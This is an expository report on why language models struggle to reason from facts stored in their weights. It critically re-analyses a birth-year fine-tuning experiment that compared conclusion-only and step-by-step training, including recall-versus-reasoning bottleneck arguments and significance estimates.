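# Why training on worked reasoning examples may not fix out-of-context reasoning

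## Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. The facts it states can come from the prompt, which is the text it is given, or from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Models reason well from facts in the prompt but often badly from facts that are only in the weights. Several research groups have tried to close this gap by training models on examples of the reasoning, but the gains on new cases were often small.

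Here are two facts about fictional people. Ann Corvell's closest friend is Piet Marrow, and Piet Marrow was born in 1994. The question is when Ann Corvell's closest friend was born.

Answering a question that combines two facts is close to trivial for a model when both facts are in the prompt, but the model may fail when it has learned them from separate training documents and sees only the question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) made almost exactly this comparison, using fictional married couples and the cities where the spouses were born. Four models, including GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could repeat them. When asked for the birth city of somebody's spouse and allowed to write only the answer, they did no better than chance. Models could combine the facts when both were in the same prompt.

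In-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts in the prompt, while out-of-context reasoning means drawing it from facts the model learned in training that are not in the prompt. Later papers cite the definition in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which describes it as the ability to "recall facts learned in training and use them at test time", even where those facts are not "directly related to the test-time prompt". In the paper's more formal version, a model reasons out of context if a training document *d* influences its output on a prompt *x*, and seeing the connection between *d* and *x* takes real understanding of both. This definition is loose because, as Berglund and colleagues concede, nearly everything a language model does relies on something outside the prompt. Ann and Piet are a clearer example, because the sentence about Piet's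 birth has no name in common with the question about Ann, so the model cannot find it by matching names.

Berglund and colleagues use "out-of-context reasoning" only for cases where the model doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, as does Owain Evans in his talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*. Other researchers also include cases with written reasoning, as long as the facts come from the weights. In this report, the term has the wider meaning, and "direct answer" refers to cases where the model must reply at once and any reasoning has to happen inside the network.

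Evans's talk distinguishes two ways a model could combine the facts internally. It could look up both facts and combine them when it answers, or it could have combined them during training, so that "Ann's closest friend was born in 1994" is already in the weights and one lookup is enough. The two mechanisms can also mix, and you can't tell from a right answer alone which of them produced it.

### Two-hop questions, and what falls outside them

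The question about Ann is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts in sequence, and the first gives the subject of the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) calls Ann the source entity, Piet the bridge entity and 1994 the target entity. The question never names the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) writes each relation as a function, so the question becomes r₂(r₁(e₁)), here birth-year(closest-friend(Ann)). "When was Piet Marrow born?" has the same answer but is a one-hop question.

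Some tasks in this literature use two facts without being two-hop questions in this sense. If the weights hold two people's birth years and the question is whether the years match, the question names both people, so there is no bridge to find. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Peng Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that needs a bridge but doesn't hint at one. Suppose a model has learned that Joe Biden was born in 1942 and that Stephen Hawking was born in the same year as Biden. To answer when Hawking was born, the model needs Biden as a bridge, but nothing in the question suggests that a second person is involved, whereas a phrase like "Ann's closest friend" describes the person to look for.

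All of these cases are deductive, because the training documents state the premises and the conclusion follows from them. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, the other main branch, no document states the key fact. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from known cities to places with labels such as "City 50337". No training document identified City 50337 as Paris, yet the model could often name its country or a food eaten there. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) includes in this branch a model's ability to describe the behaviour that fine-tuning is teaching it.

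The subject here is deductive out-of-context reasoning, and results for the inductive kind don't automatically apply to it. In *Connecting the Dots*, which tested inductive reasoning, GPT-3.5 did worse with the observations in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, the reverse of the gap in deductive reasoning. That comparison is limited because the prompt held at most 200 observations while fine-tuning used thousands, and because the researchers had picked tasks to show off inductive reasoning from training. Still, inferring a pattern from thousands of data points is a different problem from combining two plainly stated sentences, and a model can do well at one while failing at the other.

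### How a fact gets into the weights

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the network on a very large body of general text, from which the model learns long-known facts, such as that Paris is in France. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and an experimenter would use it to add newly taught facts, such as those about Ann and Piet. Invented people are useful because the pretraining text may directly answer a two-hop question about a real person, such as John Lennon's wife, and a right answer would then show memory rather than reasoning. But they make the test somewhat less realistic, and Balesni and colleagues warn that a failure on newly taught facts may come from the artificial setting.

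Both stages normally minimise the next-token loss. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and training shifts the weights in whatever direction makes this sum smaller.

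Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Many experiments instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources and was introduced by Edward Hu, Shen and colleagues in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that only B and A change. For a square matrix of side 12,288, the width of GPT-3, a rank-2 correction has about 49,000 trainable numbers, compared with 151 million in the full matrix. *LoRA* reported that the method matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on the paper's own tasks. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) summarizes later experience differently, reporting that LoRA often performs worse than full fine-tuning but disturbs less of what the model already had. When a model fails to use newly taught facts, the fine-tuning method may therefore be part of the reason.

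The network is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers that represent the text so far and passes them to the next. One run from the bottom layer to the top is a forward pass, and it produces the probabilities for a single next token. Within a pass, information only moves upward. Balesni and colleagues explain that to answer a two-hop question directly, the model has to identify Piet in a low enough layer that a higher layer can still use him to look up his birth year, 1994. If the birth year is available only in layers below the one where the model identifies Piet, the model can't look it up in that pass.

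Small models show something like this sequence. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on symbolic facts and measured which entity its internal state most resembled at each layer. The bridge entity appeared by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer started to rise only above that layer.

Chain of thought gets around the one-pass limit by having the model write out intermediate steps. If the model first writes "Ann Corvell's closest friend is Piet Marrow", that sentence becomes part of the input to later forward passes. The bridge entity, previously only in the weights, is now in the context, and the model only has to answer a one-hop question about Piet.

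### Three things called training on reasoning

"We trained the model to reason" can describe very different datasets. Here is one training example of each sort, written for Ann and Piet.

| Kind of training | Question | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion-only example | When was Ann Corvell's closest friend born? | 1994. |
| Step-by-step example | When was Ann Corvell's closest friend born? | Ann Corvell's closest friend is Piet Marrow. Piet Marrow was born in 1994. So the answer is 1994. |
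| General reasoning training (mathematics or code) | Piet Marrow was born in 1994 and Ann Corvell three years earlier. What age did Ann reach in 2020? | 1994 − 3 = 1991, and 2020 − 1991 = 29. She reached 29. |

Once a worked example about Ann is in the training set, it can't serve as a test, because the model can memorise the answer. Experimenters therefore write the examples about some people and test on others. A held-out entity is a person whose basic facts are in the training data but who appears in no reasoning example. Accuracy on these entities is the number to look for.

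The loss formula shows why conclusion-only and step-by-step examples should teach different things. With a conclusion-only example, the sum contains only the tokens of "1994", so the loss is the same whether the network went through Piet or simply attached a year to the phrase "Ann Corvell's closest friend". Attaching the year may well be easier to learn. With a step-by-step example, the sum also includes the tokens of "Piet Marrow", so the network is trained on the intermediate fact too. Balesni and colleagues describe this as the difference between outcome-based and process-based feedback. Their training set contained both kinds of example for the same couples, so the models whose direct answers were at chance level had already seen many worked cases.

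Hu and colleagues use "reasoning training" for conclusion-only examples, which give the two facts and the conclusion as separate items with no text connecting them. They use "retrieval training" for step-by-step examples. In their tests, the conclusion-only examples raised accuracy only slightly above guessing. A reader who sees only the phrase "reasoning training" in their abstract could easily think that those examples showed the reasoning.

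General reasoning training is even further removed from out-of-context reasoning. The age problem in the table states everything the solver needs to know about Ann and Piet. Mathematics and coding exercises normally do the same, though harder ones may require recalling a theorem or a library function, so the model mostly practices reasoning from premises in the prompt. The results of Hu and colleagues do not settle whether such practice also improves reasoning from stored facts. They used supervised fine-tuning on birth-year facts, and they say their study did not cover other training stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

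### Three senses of knowing a fact

Most of these papers check that the model "knows" the two facts before testing the inference. That check can mean at least three things.

A model may confirm the fact by answering yes to "Is Piet Marrow Ann Corvell's closest friend?" It may produce the fact by answering "Piet Marrow" when asked who Ann's closest friend is. From here on, "recall" means producing a stored fact from the weights. Some papers call this retrieval, but that word is better kept for fetching documents. Or the model may use the fact unprompted in another task, as when it answers 1994 to the question about Ann's friend without being asked who the friend is.

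A model can learn to confirm a fact without being able to produce it. Hu and colleagues taught their relation facts through yes-or-no questions that named both people, like "Did these two share the same birth year?", and trained until the model got more than 90 per cent of the training facts right. When the model later had to name the second person itself as a step in a written-out answer, it named the right one 0 per cent of the time. The training check had shown that the model could recognise the pair, but the inference required it to recall the second person without being given the name. Hu and colleagues connect this failure with the reversal curse, in which models that have learned "A is B" fail to answer questions that start from B.

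A model can also recall a fact without using it. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which replies in German, and then asked the models to respond as that chatbot would. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as the test allowed. But GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, trained on many paraphrases of each description, behaved as described only 17 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent before fine-tuning. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, the model had to connect the company to Pangolin and Pangolin to German, and no model scored above 9 per cent.

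Those models are old and weak, but a stronger one showed the same split. Evans's talk cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which GPT-4 had to judge which of two famous people was born first. GPT-4 could state such birth dates when asked, and comparing two written dates is easy. But its direct comparisons were barely better than chance for people born within the same ten years, and 71 per cent accurate for people born between 1900 and 1950.

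Whether a model is using facts or only producing them also depends on how much the question gives away. Hu and colleagues end their step-by-step questions with an instruction about what to look up. If the question is whether two people share a birth year, the instruction is to first analyse the birth year of each. A model that succeeds has produced two facts on request and compared them in its written answer. That is a useful ability, but whoever wrote the question had already chosen the relevant facts.

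## The birth-year experiment

The doubt about training on reasoning examples goes back to an experiment with invented birth years. Hu and four colleagues at Nanjing University published it in November 2024 through EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The preprint is titled *Limited Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They taught language models pairs of simple facts, tested whether the models could draw the obvious conclusion, and then tried several kinds of help to find out where the models failed.

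### Invented people and three tasks

So that knowledge from pretraining wouldn't affect the results, the researchers had GPT-4 make up names from fanciful words, such as ReverentDawn and FrostMirage. For each type of fact, they created 420 fictional people with such names and gave each a random birth year between 1991 and 2010. They chose birth years because the subject is simple, so a model's failure is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the question.

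The dataset contains attributes, which describe one person (BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010), and relations, which connect two people (XenoGlimmer and BlissfulHarbor were born in the same year). There are six ways to infer a third fact from two of these, and Hu and colleagues kept the three that produce something new. For instance, two "same year" relations can show that another pair of people were born in the same year, but they can't show which year it was.

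In the comparison task, the model learns from separate examples that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010 and that FrostMirage was born in 2010. The test question is whether the two share a birth year. The paper's notation for this task is A∧A→R, because two attributes lead to a relation. Other pairs in the test have different birth years, so the right answer is sometimes no.

In the transfer task (A∧R→A), the model learns one birth year (BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010) and one relation (XenoGlimmer was born in the same year as BlissfulHarbor). It then has to give XenoGlimmer's birth year in answer to a question that mentions only XenoGlimmer.

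The chain task (R∧R→R) includes no birth years. The model learns that XenoGlimmer shares a birth year with BlissfulHarbor and that BlissfulHarbor shares one with MeadowGlitter. It must then say whether XenoGlimmer and MeadowGlitter were born in the same year. The training data also includes pairs born in different years, so the right answer to some test questions is "no".

A model that guesses should get half of the comparison and chain questions right, since the answer is yes or no. For the transfer task it has to pick the exact year from 20 options, so it should guess right 5 per cent of the time.

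Each task also has a harder version that needs a little arithmetic or ordering. The comparison question becomes whether one person is older than the other, the relation in the transfer task becomes "one year older than", and the chain consists of two "older than" facts.

### How the models learned the facts

Each fact is written as a question and an answer, such as "In what year was XenoGlimmer born?" followed by a sentence giving the year. GPT-4 wrote ten phrasings for each type of fact. The training set used all ten, and the test used one. The researchers shuffled the order of two names when it didn't affect the meaning. For relations such as "older than", they kept the same order in training and testing so that the reversal curse would not add another difficulty.

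The training facts for the comparison task are all birth years, so a model might fail simply because it hadn't learned how to answer a yes-or-no question about two people. Hu and colleagues therefore added a few examples in that format about people with no connection to those in the test.

The researchers mainly used LLaMA2-13B-chat, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it with LoRA. They tested inference only after the model got more than 90 per cent of the trained facts right. They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and reported the best result, so a single badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the low scores.

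In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) suggest that the poor results may come from too little fine-tuning or too little paraphrasing. The ten phrasings and the 90 per cent requirement are some evidence against that.

The basic test covered four other models. Baichuan2-13B-chat and Pythia-12B were also trained with LoRA, while LLaMA2-7B-chat and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct were fully fine-tuned. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier reported that smaller models trained from scratch did poorly at comparing stored facts. Hu and colleagues thought such models were prone to shortcuts and preferred to add facts to larger models that already had general abilities.

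### Facts learned apart, learned together, and given in the prompt

The basic test compared three conditions. In the "separate" condition, each fact was its own training example, as in the Ann and Piet case. In the "adjacent" condition, the researchers joined the two relevant facts into one training text. One such text contained two questions, whether EclipseQuiver and XenoGlimmer share a birth year and whether MeadowGlitter and XenoGlimmer do, followed by a yes to both. In the third condition, the facts were in the prompt.

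The adjacent condition tests whether models combine facts during training. If they do, having both facts in view at once should help. But the text about EclipseQuiver never states that EclipseQuiver and MeadowGlitter match, and the next-token loss covers only what the text states, so a model would have to draw that conclusion without any direct training signal.

Here are the scores of LLaMA2-13B-chat on the simple tasks, as percentages of right answers.

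| Task | Guessing | Separate | Adjacent | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100 |
| Transfer | 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Chain | 50 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |

When the facts were in the prompt, the model was perfect on two tasks and good on the third. Hu and colleagues attributed most of its remaining errors to answer format or misunderstanding. When the same facts were in its weights instead, the model did no better than guessing. The adjacent condition added one to two points, too little to suggest that the model was combining facts as it learned them.

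The results were similar on the harder versions. The model scored between 84.7 and 100 per cent when the facts were in the prompt. When it had learned the facts separately, it scored 50.8 per cent on the comparison task, 4.0 per cent on the transfer task and 52.3 per cent on the chain task.

The other four models didn't do much better either. On the simple tasks, in both the separate and adjacent conditions, they scored between 49 and 53.3 per cent for comparison, 3.5 and 8 per cent for transfer, and 50.3 and 52.5 per cent for the chain. The two models with full fine-tuning scored within these ranges too, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

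Pythia-12B had the highest score of the four models on any yes-or-no task, 59.7 per cent on the harder comparison task with adjacent facts. It may have reached that score without combining facts. A model that recalls only one of two people's birth years can do better than guessing which of them is older by assuming that somebody born in 1992 is probably the older one.

### Ten thousand examples without the steps

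These results left open the possibility that the model had both facts available but had not learned how to use them. Its training had included no examples in which two birth years led to an answer about a pair of people. Hu and colleagues therefore trained it on such examples, an approach they call reasoning training or training with "complete reasoning data".

For part of the dataset, the researchers added only the conclusion to the two facts that imply it. In the comparison task, the training set might contain BlissfulHarbor's birth year, FrostMirage's birth year, and the question of whether the two match, with the answer yes. The researchers then tested the model on conclusions they had left out of training. They hoped it would learn the pattern from the complete cases and apply it to the incomplete ones.

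They used 10,000 training instances for these tasks, a large number for such a simple inference. The scores rose to 56 per cent on the comparison task, 7.5 per cent on the transfer task and 59.5 per cent on the chain task.

The worked examples were meant to close the gap between scores on trained facts and scores on facts in the prompt. On the comparison task, they raised the score by 5.2 points, about 11 per cent of the 49.2-point gap. They closed about 3 per cent of the gap on the transfer task and 23 per cent on the chain task.

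Hu and colleagues describe all three results as only slightly above guessing and the improvement as not significant, though their tables have no error bars. The transfer scores come in steps of half a percentage point, which would fit a test of 200 questions. On such a test, 7.5 per cent is 15 right answers where guessing would give 10, and luck could easily produce the difference. The chain result is harder to explain by luck, because a model that was guessing on 200 or more yes-or-no questions would seldom reach 59.5 per cent. The model probably did learn something from the chain examples, though far too little to be useful.

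### Examples with the steps written out

The other intervention, retrieval training, used step-by-step examples whose questions included an instruction about what to look up. For the comparison task, the instruction was to analyse both people's birth years first. The example answer gave BlissfulHarbor's year, then FrostMirage's, and concluded that the years match. In the transfer task, the instruction was to work from another person born in the same year. The example answer named BlissfulHarbor as that person, gave the year 2010 and concluded that XenoGlimmer was born in 2010 too. The chain task had a similar instruction, and its answer went through BlissfulHarbor to reach MeadowGlitter.

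The researchers used the same templates in the test as in training, and they report that the model had learned them well enough to set out the look-ups correctly in every test case. They also checked how often it recalled both facts it needed. This table compares the results with those from the conclusion-only examples.

| Task | Guessing | After conclusion-only examples | After step-by-step examples | Both facts recalled correctly |
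|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50 | 56 | 93.5 | 89.8 |
| Transfer | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Chain | 50 | 59.5 | 52.0 | 0 |

On the comparison task, the model scored close to chance when it had to answer directly, but it was right more than nine times out of ten after writing down the birth years. This closed about 87 per cent of the gap between the direct-answer score and the in-prompt score. The result also shows that the birth years were already in the weights, in a form the model could produce when asked.

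The model answered correctly more often than it recalled both years correctly because a wrong year often doesn't change the answer. If two people were born in different years and the model gets one of the years wrong, the years it writes will usually still differ, and "no" is still the right answer. If half the pairs in the test match, recall failures in 10.2 per cent of cases should lower accuracy by a little over five percentage points, and the model actually lost 6.5. Misremembered years can therefore explain almost all of its errors, leaving very few that could come from comparing the years.

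On the transfer and chain tasks, by contrast, the model followed the template and named somebody, but it never produced the right pair of facts. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the relation, which the model could confirm but not recall. A wrong name then makes the rest of the answer unreliable. On the transfer task, another person's birth year will be right about one time in 20, and the model's score of 7.5 per cent is not far above that.

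On the chain task, the model scored lower after step-by-step examples (52.0 per cent) than after conclusion-only ones (59.5 per cent). The paper doesn't discuss this difference. A plausible explanation is that the template made the model commit to a middle person it could not recall, whereas answering directly let it use any weak information it had learned about the two people in the question.

The step-by-step condition differed from the conclusion-only condition in more than its training examples. At test time, the model could also write before answering and was told in the question which kind of fact to look for. The jump on the comparison task therefore comes from all three changes combined, and the experiment did not measure their separate effects.

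### Names in other languages

Hu and colleagues ran a seventh test, a transfer task in which the relation between two names is "is the translation of". The model learns in English that XenoGlimmer was born in 2010. It also learns that the German form of the name is XenoSchimmer. The researchers then ask, in German, when XenoSchimmer was born. They tried the test in nine languages, including French, Polish, Arabic and Chinese.

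Guessing would again score 5 per cent. When the model had learned the birth year and the translation separately, it averaged 9.6 per cent over the nine languages. In the adjacent condition, where the training text put the translated name in brackets after the English one, the average rose to 11.4 per cent. In both conditions, the model answered directly from facts it had learned in training, without any reasoning examples about the people in the test.

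Scores varied widely between languages. German scored 18 per cent in both conditions, and Polish scored 16.5 and 18. Arabic scored 4 and 6, which is no better than guessing. Similar spelling may have helped with German, since XenoGlimmer and XenoSchimmer share most of their letters. It can't be the only factor, because French and Italian also use the Latin alphabet and scored 8.5 per cent in the separate condition.

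The researchers conclude that models transfer facts across languages better than across the "same year" relation, though still poorly. A translation example in training gives the English name and makes the model write the foreign one, whereas a "same year" example supplies both names in the question. This practice at producing names may partly explain the higher scores across languages, although a question in German would need the link in the opposite direction, from the foreign name back to the English one.

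### What Hu and colleagues concluded

The paper's interpretation divides the process into three stages: combining facts during training, recalling them when answering, and reasoning from them. Placing facts side by side was meant to help with the first stage, step-by-step examples with the second, and conclusion-only examples with the third.

The conclusion-only examples had a weak effect, so Hu and colleagues conclude that improving a model's reasoning ability is not enough to give it out-of-context reasoning. Their conclusion assumes that such examples improve reasoning ability, which is disputable.

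They also conclude that recall is the main bottleneck, meaning that fixing recall alone would restore most of the lost accuracy. Several of the results above support this. The model reasoned well when the facts were in its prompt, so it seemed able to do the inference. Once it wrote out birth years that it could recall, it solved the comparison task. When it couldn't recall the relation, its accuracy stayed near chance even with the steps laid out for it.

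The evidence for both conclusions is narrower than the evidence from the basic test. All five models failed to combine the trained facts, but the experiments with reasoning examples used only LLaMA2-13B-chat and only the simple tasks. It is unknown whether a fully fine-tuned model would have gained more from the 10,000 conclusion-only examples. Hu and colleagues list the restriction to supervised fine-tuning and the size of their models as limits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters because they lacked the computing resources for anything bigger.

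Later researchers have mostly used the paper's basic result. *Out-of-Context Abduction*, for example, cites the paper as evidence that language models struggle to reason across several trained facts, but does not rely on its explanation in terms of recall. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, failed on the fictional married couples, which fits this result, though Balesni and colleagues also found that models could succeed when one of the two facts had been learned long before.

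These results are from 2024, on models that were small even then, and newer models do better at answering directly. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 60 per cent of two-hop questions right without writing any steps. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model saw the facts behind these questions in pretraining, probably many times and in many contexts, so the score is weak evidence of how it would handle two birth years it had just been taught.

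## The argument that recall is the bottleneck, premise by premise

Hu and colleagues state their explanation more firmly in some places than in others. After the conclusion-only examples fail, they suggest that the limitation "may lie in the retrieval phase". In the published abstract, Hu and colleagues write that it is "due to difficulties in knowledge retrieval", with no "may". They don't lay out the argument step by step, but a fair reconstruction goes like this:

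1. The model can draw the inference when both facts are in its prompt.
2. It knows the facts, since it gets more than 90 per cent of the trained ones right.
3. Ten thousand conclusion-only examples taught it how the inference goes.
4. It still fails on new cases. So reasoning is not the bottleneck.
5. Step-by-step examples, which train it to write out the facts first, repair the comparison task. So recall is the bottleneck.

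### What it takes to be a bottleneck

To show that a stage is the bottleneck, an experimenter has to change that stage alone, leave the others as they were, and measure how much of the gap closes. Suppose a model scores A₀ when it answers directly and A₁ when the facts are in its prompt, and repairing one stage lifts the direct score to A. The repair has then restored this share of the lost accuracy:

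(A − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

If the share is more than half, that stage is the bottleneck.

Ruling out one stage isn't enough to show that the other is a bottleneck in this sense. A model might recall the two birth years it needs one time in ten, and compare recalled years no better than chance. Perfect comparison would raise its score from 50 to 55 per cent, and perfect recall would leave it at 50. A large improvement would require repairing both stages. So even if the conclusion-only examples had repaired reasoning completely, their small effect would not show that repairing recall is enough. There may also be a stage that Hu and colleagues don't treat separately, such as working out which facts to look up.

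### Predicting the step-by-step scores

If failed recall is the main thing that goes wrong once a model writes out its steps, its accuracy should follow from how often it recalls the facts. Let r be the share of questions on which it recalls both facts correctly, c its accuracy with the facts in the prompt, and g the accuracy of guessing. On a share r of the questions, the model has the right facts and should do as well as it does from the prompt. On the rest, it has at least one wrong fact and should do no better than guessing. That gives

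accuracy = r·c + (1 − r)·g

For the comparison task, this is 0.898 × 1 + 0.102 × 0.5, or 94.9 per cent.

| Task | Recall (r) | Accuracy from the prompt (c) | Guessing (g) | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 89.8 | 100 | 50 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| Transfer | 0 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Chain | 0 | 89.3 | 50 | 50 | 52.0 |

The formula and calculation are this report's, not Hu and colleagues'. They assume that facts the model writes are as useful to it as facts an experimenter supplies, and that the model performs at chance when a fact is wrong. The second assumption is about right for the comparison task if half the test pairs match.

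The predictions are close to the observed scores, but on the transfer and chain tasks this is weak evidence that recall is the bottleneck. When r is zero, c drops out of the formula, and any theory on which the model fails predicts a score near chance. A model that couldn't combine relations even after recalling them would get the same score. The step-by-step examples never raised recall of the relations above zero on these two tasks, so the experiment has no case of successful recall with which to test whether recall is the bottleneck.

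The formula can also be used to work backwards from a direct-answer score to its possible causes. After conclusion-only examples, the model scored 56 per cent on the comparison task. If it compared years perfectly inside the network, it must have recalled both of them only 12 per cent of the time. If it recalled them internally as often as it did in writing, it must have compared them correctly only 57 per cent of the time. The score is therefore equally consistent with poor internal recall and poor internal comparison.

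### Reasoning from text and reasoning from weights

LLaMA2-13B-chat scored perfectly on the comparison task when the facts were in its prompt, which shows that it can compare two written years. The argument also assumes that it can use the same skill on two stored years, but the network might use different machinery for those. Written years are in the input from the start, whereas the network has to recall stored years partway through the forward pass, early enough for later layers to compare them.

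Some evidence points to a difference. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, conclude that the core of the reasoning happens during training and not when the model answers. They studied memorised facts linked by simple relations such as equality, which is close to the "same year as" facts here. If they are right, a test with the facts in the prompt measures a different process, because the model receives those facts only when it answers. Experiments on five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* suggest that out-of-context deduction works by associating concepts, even those with no causal link, and that this mechanism produces hallucinations as well as correct generalisations. Associating concepts in this way seems unlike checking whether two written numbers are equal.

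The two results make the prompt score weaker evidence than it looks, though neither proves that the machinery is separate. Hu and colleagues have no other measure of whether the model can reason from these facts.

The prompt also makes the task easier by supplying only the facts the model needs, while the weights hold facts about hundreds of invented people. A closer match would add the birth years of several dozen other people to the prompt, so that the model had to find the right two. If accuracy then dropped sharply, part of the gap would come from selecting facts, which is separate from both recalling them and reasoning from them.

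### A pair the model can confirm but not complete

The claim that the model knows the facts is well supported for birth years, because training made it produce the year, which it must also do in the comparison task.

The model learned the "same year as" facts differently, from yes-or-no questions that name both people. One question in Hu and colleagues' paper begins "Did XenoGlimmer and MeadowGlitter". The answer repeats both names, but the model can copy them from the question, so it only has to recall the yes or no from its weights. The other relations between people in the sample data, such as being a year older, have the same format.

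Training on the question text as well would not obviously help. The model would then have to predict which name follows "Did XenoGlimmer and", but some training questions pair people born in different years. For example, one question pairs XenoGlimmer with InfiniteBreeze, and the answer is no. The model would therefore learn which people appear together in questions, whether or not they share a birth year.

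So the model may never have learned to produce the second name, and the training format may have caused the 0 per cent recall on the transfer and chain tasks. The comparison with the reversal curse is reasonable, but it suggests a general weakness of language models. The simpler explanation is that nobody trained this model to do what the test required.

Other research supports the distinction between recognising and producing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished encoding a fact from knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it gives the right answer more than half the time on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the source text leading up to the fact. It knows the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions, two in the direction of the source text and two in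 reverse. A yes-or-no question about a named pair meets neither definition, since the model only has to produce a verdict.

When the models had to produce the answer, nearly all of them did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had the association in both directions but had trouble producing one of the two associated items.

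Their facts are long known, so a model has probably seen them in many forms. Even so, a nine-point gap is much smaller than the total failure in the birth-year experiment. Difficulty with reverse questions could explain part of that failure, but the yes-or-no format is the more likely reason recall was exactly zero.

The missing control would teach the same relations in a form that makes the model produce the second name. The training text could be "XenoGlimmer was born in the same year as BlissfulHarbor", with the names in either order, and the researchers could check recall by asking for the missing name before testing inference. If recall reached 89.8 per cent, as it did for pairs of birth years, the two-stage formula predicts about 90 per cent on the transfer task and 85 per cent on the chain task with written steps. Scores near those figures would support the recall explanation, while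 scores still near chance despite good recall would count heavily against it.

"Same year as" is an awkward relation for such a test because it has many right answers. With 420 people and 20 possible birth years, about 20 others share any given person's year. A relation with a single answer, like Ann Corvell's closest friend, would make it clearer whether the model had recalled the fact or named someone at random.

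### What the conclusion-only examples taught

Before it saw any reasoning examples, the model already compared birth years perfectly when they were given in the prompt, so it didn't need to learn that equal years mean "yes". The examples could at most teach it to apply that rule to facts in its weights. The only evidence on whether they did is the test on new cases, which the model mostly failed. Hu and colleagues take that failure to show that better reasoning is not enough, but they would first need evidence that the model's reasoning had improved.

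Alternatively, the model may have memorised the examples, since it can lower the loss on a conclusion-only example without using the underlying facts. Accuracy on the training conclusions would help test this, but Hu and colleagues do not report it separately. Accuracy near 100 per cent would mean the model learned the examples without learning anything that carried over. If it was near 56 per cent, the model hadn't even learned the examples, and the test result would be better evidence about this training run than about reasoning examples in general.

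Hu and colleagues list a limit of 300 updates, a batch size of 128 and four accumulation steps. That allows about four passes through 10,000 instances if the batch size already includes the accumulation, and about 15 if it doesn't. The model could have memorised much of the data in that time, but there is no way to know without the training accuracy.

It is also unclear how much the test cases differed from the training examples. Hu and colleagues describe holding out conclusions, which is weaker than holding out people. In the comparison task, the model might have seen BlissfulHarbor in several reasoning examples and then been tested on a new question that paired BlissfulHarbor with someone else. Such overlap would make the test easier, which would make the low scores more striking but the small gains harder to interpret. For instance, if most questions about a person had the answer yes,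 the model could do slightly better than chance on that person without comparing anything.

### Whether 56 and 59.5 differ from chance

Hu and colleagues say the gains from these examples are not significant. Checking this requires the number of test questions, which they do not state but which can be estimated from the scores. Allowing for rounding, most of the yes-or-no scores on the simple tasks are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which fits 400 questions. Most scores on the harder comparison task fit 380 questions instead. Dropping the questions about one of 20 birth years would reduce 400 to 380, and Hu and colleagues did exclude people with the latest birth year from that task.

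The test after the conclusion-only examples may have been smaller, because the researchers moved some of the conclusions into the training set. Scores of 56 and 59.5 per cent are possible with either 200 or 400 questions. The table gives the probability that a guessing model would score at least as far from 50 per cent, in either direction. The reported scores are the best of three learning rates, which gives a guessing model three chances to score well, so the last column multiplies each probability by three. These figures, too, are this report's own calculations.

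| Task and score | Questions | Probability under guessing | Corrected for three learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 56 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Comparison, 56 | 400 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Chain, 59.5 | 200 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| Chain, 59.5 | 400 | 0.0002 | under 0.001 |

The chain result differs from chance at the usual threshold of 0.05 with either sample size. The comparison result misses that threshold after the correction, though only narrowly with 400 questions. The transfer score of 7.5 per cent has a probability of about 0.1 on 200 questions even before the correction. So "not significant" is fair for the comparison and transfer tasks but probably wrong for the chain task.

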